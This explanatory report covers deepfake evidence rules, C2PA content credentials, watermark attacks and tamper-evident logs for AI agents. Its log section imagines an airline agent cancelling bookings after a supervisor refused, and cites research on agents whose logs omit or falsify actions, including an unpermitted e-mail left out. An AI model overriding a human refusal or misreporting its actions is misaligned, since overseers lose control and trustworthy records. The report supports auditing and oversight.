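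Both have worked on systems for labelling AI-made media, so they know the technical problems well, but they also come from companies that promote labelling as an answer. A court does not need Anderson's prediction to be right. If current tools cannot reliably identify a fake, the judge in the voicemail case has to rely on the phone, the call records and the people involved. Signed data that a camera attaches at capture might help with some recordings, but few old voicemails will have it.

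The panel also included Farid, V. S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University and James Horan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, along with a forensic expert witness and a litigation support specialist from the federal defender system. The committee had asked for practitioners because its two earlier symposia on AI had mostly covered how the technology works.

Neither Rule 901(c) nor Rule 707 has reached the next formal stage. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Iowa's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) reproduces the latest invitation to comment on proposed federal rules, and the only evidence rules it includes are Rules 104 and 902. The parent committee, which must approve any draft before the public can comment on it, next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court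 Evidence Rules Set for May*.

Both drafts look unlikely to be adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. It attributes this to concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement over how to define AI.

### Acting now or waiting

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that courts already had sufficient tools to deal with deepfakes, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still thinks so. Several committee members agree, saying that judges have long experience with forgery and that anyone who offers a fake commits a crime. Shapiro added that a special rule might encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. She also expected judges to excuse criminal defendants from the draft's requirement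 of notice before trial.

The present rule may be worse for prosecutors than the draft, though her concern about surprise is reasonable. One member imagined a defendant playing a fabricated video of a prosecution witness in a damning situation, which the government would learn of only when the video started. The member accepted that the defence could present that video under the existing standards, and Capra suggested that Rule 901(c) would better protect the government. The draft would let prosecutors who produced evidence of fabrication demand better proof of authenticity.

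Existing rules do not offer an easy substitute. A member asked whether judges could already shift the burden of proof in this way, and another replied that Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a jury to find an item authentic. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article in the *University of Chicago Legal Forum*, suggests using Rule 403 to weigh a disputed item's value against the risk of unfair prejudice before a jury sees it. But as Capra has pointed out in the debate over Rule 707, judges applying Rule 403 must assume that the evidence is true, which is what the parties dispute in a deepfake case.

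Courts are also reaching inconsistent results. Capra described a New York appeals court that excluded a video as an inadequately authenticated deepfake. The dissent objected that the majority had made the proponent disprove fabrication from the start. A federal court in Virginia let a witness authenticate a video despite a credible challenge. Capra thought the draft would change both outcomes, because the challenger in New York would have to produce evidence first and the proponent in Virginia would have to meet the higher standard.

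The small number of reported challenges is a good reason not to rush a rule, but less of a reason to put off seeking public comment. Because the committee did not publish the draft in the summer of 2026, the draft, like Rule 707, is unlikely to take effect before December 2029. Keeping a finished text in reserve would save drafting time, but it would still have to go through the comment period and approvals. State courts often copy the federal rules, and Furman thought that deepfakes might appear in state courts first, especially in family cases.

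One member objected that the committee normally publishes a rule when it is ready to propose it, and that the public might misunderstand a draft published to gather information. The committee could address this by stating that it has not decided whether to adopt the draft. Publication would also bring comments on the draft's two main faults, its restriction to generative AI and its unclear treatment of sworn denials. On balance, the committee should publish the draft now and decide whether to adopt it when there are more cases to study.

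Better evidence may come from outside the trial courts. The Department of Justice has been surveying administrative law judges, who decide claims such as those for disability and veterans' benefits. Many of the people who appear before them have no lawyer. These claims often depend on medical reports, which a person can now fabricate with a chatbot as easily as they can fake a voicemail with a cloning program. The draft would cover documents as well as recordings, although most of the discussion has been about video and sound.

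Until a court or a new rule changes the standard, the manager in the voicemail case can demand the woman's phone before trial and show the jury that the phone company has no record of the call. But he probably cannot keep the jury from hearing the message if the colleague testifies that she recognises his voice.

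## Provenance data attached to photographs, recordings and documents

Some cameras, phones and AI programs now attach provenance data (information about a file's origin and later edits) to files. Ordinary photo metadata, such as the date and camera model, is a simple form of provenance data, but anyone can alter it with free software. Newer systems protect the data with a digital signature.

The leading standard, known publicly as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the BBC.

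### From the phone to the viewer

Suppose a cyclist breaks her wrist in a pothole, photographs it with a phone that supports Content Credentials, and sues the city. The specification from C2PA (2026) describes what happens when she takes the picture:

1. The phone writes statements about the photo, called assertions. They can include details of the phone, the location and a small preview.
2. It computes a hash value from the image and adds it to the assertions, which ties them to this photo.
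3. It lists the assertions in a record called a claim and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a bundle called a manifest and stores this inside the photo file.

The city's lawyer can then open the photo in a checking program, which C2PA calls a validator. The program first checks the signature and the signing certificate, an electronic document that links a key to its holder and is unrelated to the certificates that courts accept. C2PA keeps a list of approved certificate issuers. Finally, the program recomputes the hash value, so the check fails if someone has edited the photo to enlarge the pothole since the phone signed it.

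The signature on a photograph's C2PA manifest identifies the phone that took it, not the person who used the phone. Under C2PA's current rules, only hardware and software can sign a manifest, according to IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), a guide from a standards body for the news industry. A publisher that wants to attach its own name adds a separate statement and signs it with a second certificate.

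The standard also covers sound, video and PDF files, and version 2.3 added plain text. A company could therefore sign an incident report in much the same way.

### How an AI edit appears

Before she files her claim, the cyclist uses an AI tool to remove a passer-by from the left edge of the photo. If her editing program supports the standard, it keeps the phone's manifest and adds one of its own. Together they might contain these entries:

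| Event | Recorded action | Recorded source |
|---|---|---|
| The phone takes the photo | Created | Captured by a device |
| The editing program opens it | Opened | The phone's signed photo |
| The AI tool removes the passer-by | Edited | AI, left edge only |

C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) explains that the standard can mark AI use for each action and each part of an image. A city reviewing a photo of a pothole could see that AI had changed the left edge but not the pothole. This is much more useful than a single "made with AI" label, which would make the whole photo look suspect.

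The program can also record the prompt and settings. A new type of assertion describes the model and the degree of human oversight. An airline could use it to declare that a supervisor reviewed an AI-drafted report, but the signature would not prove that the supervisor read it.

The edit changes the image, so it no longer matches the phone's hash value. A checking program can test only the newest manifest against the edited image. To confirm that the cyclist changed nothing else, the city needs the original photo, so she should keep it.

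### Watermarks and what survives copying

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, as tiny changes to an image's pixels or a recording's sound. One program embeds it and another reads it. AI companies use watermarks because they stay in the image when its metadata is lost.

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, tested how well a watermark survives. They generated 500 images and embedded a 256-bit mark in each with Pixel Seal, a program from Meta. They counted the mark as present if the detection software recovered at least 192 bits correctly. An unmarked image gets about 128 right by chance.

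| What happens to the image | Signed metadata | Pixel Seal watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone saves it again with JPEG compression | The hash value no longer matches | Readable in all 500 |
| Someone crops 10 percent and resizes it | The hash value no longer matches | Readable in all 500 |
| Someone takes a screenshot | The new file has no manifest | Readable in all 500 (simulated) |

Even in the worst case, the watermark reader recovered about 231 of the 256 bits. But the researchers chose Pixel Seal because it is among the most robust watermarks available, and others may do worse. Text is especially hard to watermark because paraphrasing can remove the signal.

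A watermark that survives editing can't show that an image is unedited, and it holds too little data for a full history. C2PA therefore allows a watermark to carry a reference number, which a checking program can use to find a stored copy of the manifest. A fingerprint, a value computed from an image's general appearance, can serve the same purpose. Both methods work only if someone keeps the stored copy.

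Watermarks survive ordinary copying much more easily than a deliberate attack. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) tested 48 pairings of attack and target on two sets of images and reports that image watermarks can be easily erased. Whoever marks an image last can then plausibly claim to have made it. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that existing removal methods often fail on a different kind of watermark, but it presents a new method meant to overcome this limit.

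Forging a watermark is a greater danger in court than removing one. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Elsahar, Lacatusu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can copy a watermark onto another image from a single marked example, without knowing how the watermarking system works. Someone could use this to make a genuine photo appear to come from an AI model. A watermark is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence of AI origin, and a missing watermark is very weak evidence that a photo is real.

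### What a valid credential proves

If every check succeeds, the holder of a particular key signed these statements, nobody has changed them since, and the protected parts of the file still match. For the cyclist, that is good evidence that her photo came from a certain model of phone and that nobody has edited the image since. It does not show who held the phone or where she fell. It also does not show that there was a pothole, because the phone would sign a photo of a picture on a screen in the same way.

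The standard's vocabulary may mislead lawyers. C2PA's glossary defines authenticity as a set of facts that a program can verify "as not having been tampered with". Courts would call that integrity. A screen reading "authenticity verified" does not necessarily show that an item is what the party presenting it claims it is.

Signed statements can also mislead by omission, because the standard does not require a signer to disclose that AI made an image. Nemecek and colleagues gave their AI images a manifest that mentioned only an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0". They submitted one to the public Content Credentials checking site, which displayed it as edited by a human, with no mention of AI. The site did warn that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. They expect a commercial certificate would remove the warning.

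The watermark in the same images still identified them as AI-generated. The researchers compared the two signals and found the contradiction in all 2,000 test images, including the compressed and cropped ones. A forensic expert should therefore check both signals, although this would not help if the image never had a watermark or the forger had removed it.

A genuine photo can also acquire an accurate but damaging AI label. Someone working for the city could use an AI tool to brighten one corner of the cyclist's photo and then circulate it. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), calls attempts to make real content look synthetic, or synthetic content look real, "reversal" attacks. It recommends that verification sites show where in the image each edit occurred.

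### The Nikon case

PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that a Nikon camera would sign a picture it had not taken. He used two Z6 III cameras and turned on Content Credentials in only one. He took a picture with the other, then moved the memory card to the signing camera. Its multiple exposure mode can overlay a new shot on a stored picture, and the camera signed the image he made this way.

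Nikon suspended the service, citing only "an issue" in a notice quoted in RedShark News' *Nikon suspends C2PA on Z6 III*. Horshack then got the camera to sign a wholly AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the suspension only stopped owners from installing new certificates, so cameras that already had one could still sign.

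The company also said it would revoke every certificate issued so far, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revoking a certificate works only if those verifying an image check whether its certificate has been revoked. heise online's *Photo news* notes that other verification sites continued to accept the false images.

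Verification tools do not always show that a certificate has been revoked. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025. When the researchers later checked a signed AI image, Adobe's tool accepted the signature and another approved tool rejected it, but neither showed the revocation. The standard makes checking for revocation optional because looking up a certificate can reveal who is viewing which file.

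A litigant could therefore choose the tool that gives the more favorable answer. A court should ask which program and version produced a result, on what date, and whether it checked for revoked certificates. The opponent should also run a second program. Revoking every certificate, however, casts doubt on genuine photos that honest owners had signed.

Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photo's location in a part of the file that the hash value does not cover, so that owners can remove it for privacy. The same researchers changed the location in a signed photo, and an approved checking program displayed the false one without a warning. If the city says that the pothole is on a private road, the cyclist could not settle the matter with the location in such a photo. The researchers also found problems with timestamps and expired certificates, which affect any signature that a court examines years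 later.

Golaszewski and colleagues, who include a researcher from the US National Security Agency, conclude that nobody should rely on C2PA for legal evidence yet. They are right that a court should not treat a valid credential as proof by itself. But their concrete examples show what an attacker could do and don't establish how often such attacks happen, and courts routinely accept less secure evidence, such as testimony from a witness who recognises a voice. A credential can still add weight to other evidence if the court knows its limits. C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro, but version 2.4 addressed none of the remaining concerns.

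Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, conclude that provenance data from an ordinary offline camera cannot give high-confidence results. An attacker can own the camera and experiment with it in private, as Horshack did, whereas an AI company can keep its signing key on its own guarded servers. They recommend secure hardware inside the device. Signing certificates under version 2.3 can show how secure a device is, which would help a court decide how much weight to give its signature.

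### How many files carry the data

Most genuine photos have no credentials. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) examined 7,350 images from 477 news sites on 1 November 2026 and found C2PA data in 0.54 percent, or about 40 images. The count doesn't show how many of the other images never had the data and how many lost it during publication.

An earlier count in July, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026), found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images. Thirteen were valid, one image had changed after signing, and one certificate had expired. OpenAI had signed six, more than any other organisation, and four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website. None of the signers was a camera maker. Fifteen images is a tiny sample, but the results are a reason not to treat a credential as a sign that a photo is real.

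Social media platforms often fail to display provenance information even when AI companies supply it. For an audit in March 2026, a journalist at the publication Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives the share that each platform labelled as AI:

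| Platform | AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67 percent |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images |

Whether platforms labelled AI-generated content depended partly on which company's tool made it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not label some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised.

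The audit looked for labels and did not check whether the platforms kept the underlying data. A platform may keep a manifest without showing it, or read it and delete it. A lawyer who finds an important photo on Instagram should therefore ask the person who took it for the original file, and should not draw conclusions from a missing label.

### Legal duties in the European Union and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop AI systems (providers) to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form machines can detect, as far as technically feasible. People and organisations that use the systems (deployers) must label deepfakes and some published text. These duties began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had a grace period until 2 December, which has now ended (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for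 AI-generated content* links this grace period to the marking duty in Article 50(2).

The Act does not specify a technology. A code of practice sets out practical steps, and Reed Smith reports that it has now been formally recognized as adequate. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), but the Act's duties are mandatory. Young and colleagues put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of a company's global revenue, whichever is higher.

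California's AI Transparency Act also began to apply on 2 August 2026. Its first duties cover publicly accessible services with more than one million monthly visitors or users (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). Later stages cover platforms and device makers (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, bill text).

| Start date | Who must act | Main duties in California |
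|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Large AI image, video and audio services | Put a hidden disclosure in all output, offer users a visible one, and provide a public detection tool |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Embed provenance data by default in new devices and give users a choice about including it |

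The platform duty could help courts most in the near future, because a file that passes through social media may keep its history. However, Young and colleagues warn that platforms may also display ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit. A court would need to know whether the displayed information was digitally signed.

The hidden disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible, but the removal studies suggest that this often will not be feasible. A determined forger can also avoid the mark. Before their experiment, Nemecek and colleagues turned off the watermark built into Stable Diffusion XL, an image model that people can run on their own computers. These laws will therefore help to identify content from people who use mainstream services and make no effort to hide it, but will do less to expose someone who plans to deceive a court.

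### Whether provenance favours the better equipped

The cyclist doesn't need credentials to get her photo admitted, because she can testify that she took it. Credentials would help more if no witness saw the event, or if a judge applied the higher standard in draft Rule 901(c). She would still need someone to explain the checking program's result, in person or through a certificate under Rule 902(13).

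Not everyone can produce such evidence. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony have offered credentials mostly on expensive or professional cameras, and Google offers them on its Pixel phones. Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds them to images edited with AI, which does not help the owner of an unedited photo. A publisher pays from hundreds to a few thousand dollars or euros a year for the certificate that attaches its name, according to IPTC's guide. A city could afford signed cameras and a managed archive, while the cyclist may have a five-year-old phone. Brinsa argues that courts will increasingly rely on a file's history, and that someone usually owns that history.

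Cost alone is a weak objection to relying on provenance data. Parties already differ in how well they keep records, and a court should not ignore good evidence because the other side has none. Public websites that check provenance data also let a poorer party test a richer opponent's files.

The objection is much stronger if courts begin to hold missing credentials against people. In its guide, IPTC hopes that the absence of C2PA data will one day be enough to suggest that content "might not be trustworthy". That may be reasonable for a newsroom choosing pictures, but in court it would penalise people who own an old phone, send a photo through an app that removes metadata, or remove the data for safety, as a woman might to hide her location from a violent former partner. Young and colleagues want the industry to prevent people from discrediting genuine media that lacks provenance.

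California's 2028 duty will reduce the gap only slowly, because it applies to devices first produced for sale from that year (Mayer Brown, 2025). Older phones will stay exempt for as long as people use them.

Judges can avoid most of the unfairness by treating missing provenance data as significant only when there is reason to expect the data to be there. If the cyclist says that her photo came straight from a phone that signs every picture, and the file has no manifest, the city can fairly ask why. But the court can infer nothing about the pothole from a missing manifest if her phone could never sign pictures.

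## Logs that reveal later changes

A digital signature on a photograph shows whether anyone has edited that file. A log needs a further safeguard because a person can delete a whole entry and leave the others intact. Engineers link the entries through their hash values so that a later change or deletion leaves a mismatch. The links can show a court that someone changed the log, but they don't prevent the change.

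### Four linked entries

Suppose the airline's log has four entries about the cancelled tickets. Each entry contains the hash value of the one before it, which makes the log a hash chain. The first entry has no predecessor, so it contains zeros instead. The table uses invented four-character values.

| Entry | Previous entry's hash | Text | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 13:41 agent asks to cancel 212 bookings | 7b1e |
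| 2 | 7b1e | 13:50 supervisor refuses bulk cancellation | c94a |
| 3 | c94a | 14:02 agent cancels 212 bookings | 25d0 |
| 4 | 25d0 | 14:09 agent e-mails the passengers | e863 |

The program computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous hash. *Mandato* (2026), which proposes a system for controlling AI agents, writes this as hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ), where hᵢ is the hash of entry i, H is the hash function, rᵢ is the entry's content, and ‖ joins the previous hash to that content.

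Weeks later, a manager changes "refuses" to "approves" in the second entry to hide that the agent ignored a refusal. The altered entry now has the hash 3f77, but the third entry still contains c94a. A program that recomputes the hashes will find this mismatch. Every other link still matches, so the change must be in the second entry.

The manager can remove the mismatch by writing 3f77 into the third entry. That changes the third entry's hash to 90bc, which has to go into the fourth entry, whose hash becomes 51af. The log is now consistent, although it is still false. A longer log would not be much harder to rebuild. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured about 48 microseconds to record and link an entry, so a million entries would take less than a minute. Signing the entries would not help if the airline holds the key, because it could sign the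 new versions too.

The remedy is to give the latest hash to someone the airline does not control. If the airline deposited e863 with an outside service at 14:10, the rebuilt log will not match the deposit.

| Comparison | Only entry 2 altered | Chain rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1's hash and the copy in entry 2 | 7b1e, 7b1e: match | 7b1e, 7b1e: match |
| Entry 2's hash and the copy in entry 3 | 3f77, c94a: **no match** | 3f77, 3f77: match |
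| Entry 3's hash and the copy in entry 4 | 25d0, 25d0: match | 90bc, 90bc: match |
| Entry 4's hash and the outside deposit | e863, e863: match | 51af, e863: **no match** |

The deposit also protects the newest entry, which has no entry after it to expose a change. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, the chain by itself revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry.

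### Choosing where and how often to deposit

Engineers call this kind of deposit "anchoring". The outsider can be a timestamp service, a public log or a blockchain, which is a ledger that many independent computers copy and check. Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer a public blockchain for disputes between organisations, because the other methods require both sides to agree beforehand on whom to trust. That advantage matters less in court, where a judge can find a timestamp service trustworthy even if the passenger had never heard of it.

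The airline can still rewrite anything it has recorded since its last deposit, so it should make deposits often. At one entry per second, a deposit after every 100 entries leaves at most 100 seconds unprotected. The researchers estimate that this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Cutting the gap to ten seconds would raise the cost on the low-cost network to $22.95. They measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the prices, which fluctuate.

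An operator could also delay a deposit while it edits the log. A regular schedule makes the delay visible, but only if an outsider checks for it.

### Proving one entry without showing the rest

A passenger who wants to check a single entry in a hash chain would need every later entry to connect it to the deposited hash, and those later entries contain other people's bookings. A Merkle tree solves this problem by combining hashes in pairs.

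With four entries, the program hashes each one to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. Finally, it hashes AB and CD together to get a single value called the root, which the airline deposits.

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the airline gives the passenger that entry and two hashes, D and AB. She hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get the root. If her result equals the deposited root, the entry was in the log when the airline made the deposit. The two hashes are called an inclusion proof.

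Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Working systems may send somewhat more. *Right to History* (2026) cites a 2009 design by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach that needed 3 KB for 80 million events, where the minimum is 27 hashes, or 864 bytes.

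An inclusion proof reveals the hashes of other entries but not their text. Bindschaedler and colleagues add a separate encryption key for each entry, so an airline can open three entries out of a thousand for an auditor and keep the rest closed. But the program derives those keys from a single batch key, and anyone who obtains it can read every entry in the batch. A court that wants to protect other passengers should therefore order the airline to hand over only the keys to particular entries.

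### Public logs and the danger of two versions

The best-known use of Merkle trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that link websites to their keys. If a careless or hacked issuer certifies an impostor's key for a bank's website, the bank can find the false certificate in the logs. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of AI agents' work, places these logs at the end of a line of research that began with Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps and continued with Schneier and Kelsey's logs for computers that an intruder might take over.

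A public log of this kind is append-only, meaning its operator may add entries but not change or remove them. Anyone who kept yesterday's root can check this with a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's.

The airline could try to get around this by keeping two logs. It might show a regulator one in which the supervisor refused the cancellations, and show the passenger another in which the supervisor approved them. The airline only adds entries to each log, so both readers' checks succeed. *Right to History* says consistency proofs guarantee that a log has not split in this way, but this holds only if the readers compare their roots.

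A public deposit makes that comparison easy, because everyone can look up the same root. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, checking against the deposited roots revealed all ten split logs, while neither the chain nor the tree revealed any. If an airline deposited a root for each version, the two conflicting deposits in its name would be strong evidence of misconduct.

### Events that never reach the log

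These methods protect an entry only after someone has made it. They cannot reveal an event nobody entered or an entry that was false from the start.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, showed that a hash chain does not detect records that were falsified as they were written. They added a hash chain to the records of aider, a program that lets a language model edit computer code, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

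Gaps also occur without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, another coding program, accepts one action at a time. If the model proposes three in one reply, the program rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, the researchers found actions missing from the records of 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs. Across all programs, only 33 of the 365 unaltered records they checked would have misled a reader. A company could perfectly seal a log with missing actions without knowing about the gaps.

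Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a better seal cannot reveal an action left out of the log. If an agent sends three e-mails with permission, its log is the same as if it had also sent a fourth without permission and left it out. Every hash, signature and deposit is identical, so the log alone cannot show whether the fourth e-mail was sent.

A record that someone else keeps can show the difference. In Zhao's example, the company's mail server shows four e-mails where the agent's log has three. Dai and colleagues tested the idea by keeping a separate record of the messages between the program and the model. They compared it with the program's own record and detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. AI models that read the program's record without this comparison did much worse, and the best of them detected about half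 of the alterations.

The stranded passenger may also be able to find a second record. If another company runs the reservation system, and its records list 230 cancellations but the airline's log lists only 212, she has good reason to demand an explanation. The mismatch would not show what happened, since an employee might have cancelled the other 18 by hand. Zhao's proof also assumes that the keeper of the second record is accurate and outside the operator's control. A log from a separate company meets these conditions better than one from another department of the airline.

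Hardware attestation can make it harder to omit entries. A secure part of the processor hashes the logging program and signs the result with a key built into the chip. An outsider can compare this hash with the published program's hash, and a match shows that the airline has not substituted a version that skips awkward entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attesting the gateway through which the agent acts, but have not yet built this. They acknowledge that someone might steal the attestation key or find a way around the protected area.

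Attestation also shows only that a program is genuine. The researchers ran SWE-agent exactly as its developers released it, so attestation would have confirmed that it was genuine even though it left out the rejected replies.

### What tamper-evident logging costs

Linking and signing entries takes little time. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports about 102 microseconds for a signature and less than 15 to add a link to a chain, while a call to a language model or another remote service takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. *CascadeLedger* (2026) measured a median of 0.41 milliseconds per request, with about four events in each. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, roughly one entry in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the program was preparing a deposit, which a company could do in the background.

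The same system used 512 bytes per entry, compared with 272 for a plain log. Most of the increase comes from recording more detail about each action, and only 36 bytes come from the hashes and batch data. At 512 bytes each, the airline's 212 cancellations would take up about 109 kilobytes. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) reduced the cryptographic data to 0.672 bytes per record by handling records in batches of 256.

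Audit logs take up noticeable storage for very large operators. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that a million agent runs a day, each with a thousand recorded steps, would produce about half a terabyte of audit records daily. Checking an outside ledger while the agent waits also adds delay. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) measured average delays of 51 to 157 milliseconds across four ledgers when an agent looked up an add-on before loading it.

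These figures come from prototypes. Bindschaedler and colleagues relied mainly on simulated work and checked it against only 38 events from real coding agents. The measurements also leave out the staff who guard the keys and the cost of keeping full records for years. Even so, a company would struggle to convince a court that a hash chain would have made its agent too slow.

A more believable excuse is that the company used standard software. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for building AI agents and found none that keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the program that wrote it.

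### An American storage rule and European presumptions

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once required securities brokers and dealers to keep electronic records in storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. Amendments in the Federal Register (2022) now allow firms to keep an audit trail instead, according to an SEC guide.

The current text on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires the audit trail to include every modification and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The trail must also let the firm recreate the original record. Under either option, the firm must automatically verify that it is storing records completely and accurately, and must produce them immediately when regulators ask. A senior executive or an unaffiliated third party must promise in writing to supply the records if the firm doesn't.

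The rule doesn't apply to airlines, but in the four-entry log, unalterable storage would have blocked the manager's edit, while an audit trail would have kept both "refuses" and "approves", along with the manager's name. But the rule doesn't require hashes or outside deposits, so someone who could also secretly edit the audit trail might remove the evidence. Regulators rely on inspections and penalties to deter this.

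One advantage of the American rule over any hash chain is that the absence of a required record can itself be a violation, because the rule works alongside Rule 17a-3, which lists records that a broker must make.

The European Union's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic signatures and related services, tells courts what to presume about certain records. The presumptions apply only to "qualified" services, whose providers a national authority has approved and supervises. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex includes four that could apply to logs:

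| Qualified service | What a court presumes |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | The date and time are accurate, and the data is unchanged |
| Seal, the equivalent of a signature for an organisation | The data is unchanged and comes from the stated source |
| Electronic ledger | The records are in the correct order and unchanged |
| Electronic archive | The data kept its integrity and origin while the provider stored it |

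If the airline had obtained a qualified timestamp for e863, anyone who disputed the time or the hash would have to produce evidence against it. The passenger could benefit from this presumption as much as the airline, since the timestamp would expose a rebuilt log. The presumption covers only the deposited hash, so someone would still have to show the court that the disputed entry leads to that hash.

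None of these presumptions covers whether an entry is true or whether the log includes every event. *Mandato* proposes sealing its logs with qualified timestamps and states that an auditor could then verify their completeness without trusting the operator. Given Zhao's proof, completeness here can mean only that no recorded entry is missing.

The presumptions also leave out public blockchains. Sorge and Leicht (2022) pointed out that eIDAS assumes individual trusted providers, whereas a blockchain depends on many parties working together. The EU has since added provisions on ledgers, but they still require qualified providers to create and manage a qualified ledger. A deposit on Ethereum therefore earns no presumption, although a court cannot reject it merely because it is electronic or unqualified.

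The American rule requires firms to keep records but does not specify how much weight a court should give them. The EU regulation does not require businesses to use qualified services, but it gives those that do an advantage in court. The European presumptions do not help a passenger whose airline chose not to use a qualified service.

### Keeping old signatures credible

A lawsuit may depend on a log that is ten or twenty years old, and the cryptography that protects it may not last that long. If someone learns how to work out secret keys from public ones, they can sign a new document with an old date, and it will pass every check. Genuine signatures of the same kind then lose most of their value as evidence, because a court cannot tell them from forgeries.

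The owner of a log can prevent this by renewing its timestamps in time:

1. In 2026 the airline signs the root of its log and gets a timestamp for it.
2. In 2027, while forging the signature is still impractical, the airline sends the root, the signature and the first timestamp to a service that uses a stronger algorithm. The service timestamps all three together.
3. In 2038 a court checks the 2027 timestamp, whose algorithm is still sound. It shows that the signature already existed in 2027, when nobody could have forged it.

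A renewal made after forgery becomes practical is worth little, because the new timestamp could be protecting a forgery. If the hash function weakens, the airline must also hash the whole log again with a stronger one, because a new timestamp on the old hash would equally protect any forged log with the same hash. The airline must therefore keep the log as well as the hashes.

The stronger algorithm will probably be a post-quantum signature, which relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published standards for such signatures. On 2 December 2026 the US government urged organisations to adopt them faster, and eight technology companies backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

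Three days later, the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave part of the reason in a joint statement. They reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

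The statement doesn't name any algorithms, so a lawyer cannot use it to show that a particular signature is weak or was forged. It does offer some reassurance about hash chains, because one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards is built from hash functions, including SHA-256. A serious weakness in SHA-256 would probably have affected that standard too, which suggests that the problem is elsewhere, perhaps in older kinds of signature.

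Newer algorithms can fail as well. Earlier in 2026, researchers at Anthropic used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in production. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to switch algorithms as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them. For records, that means planning to renew timestamps repeatedly.

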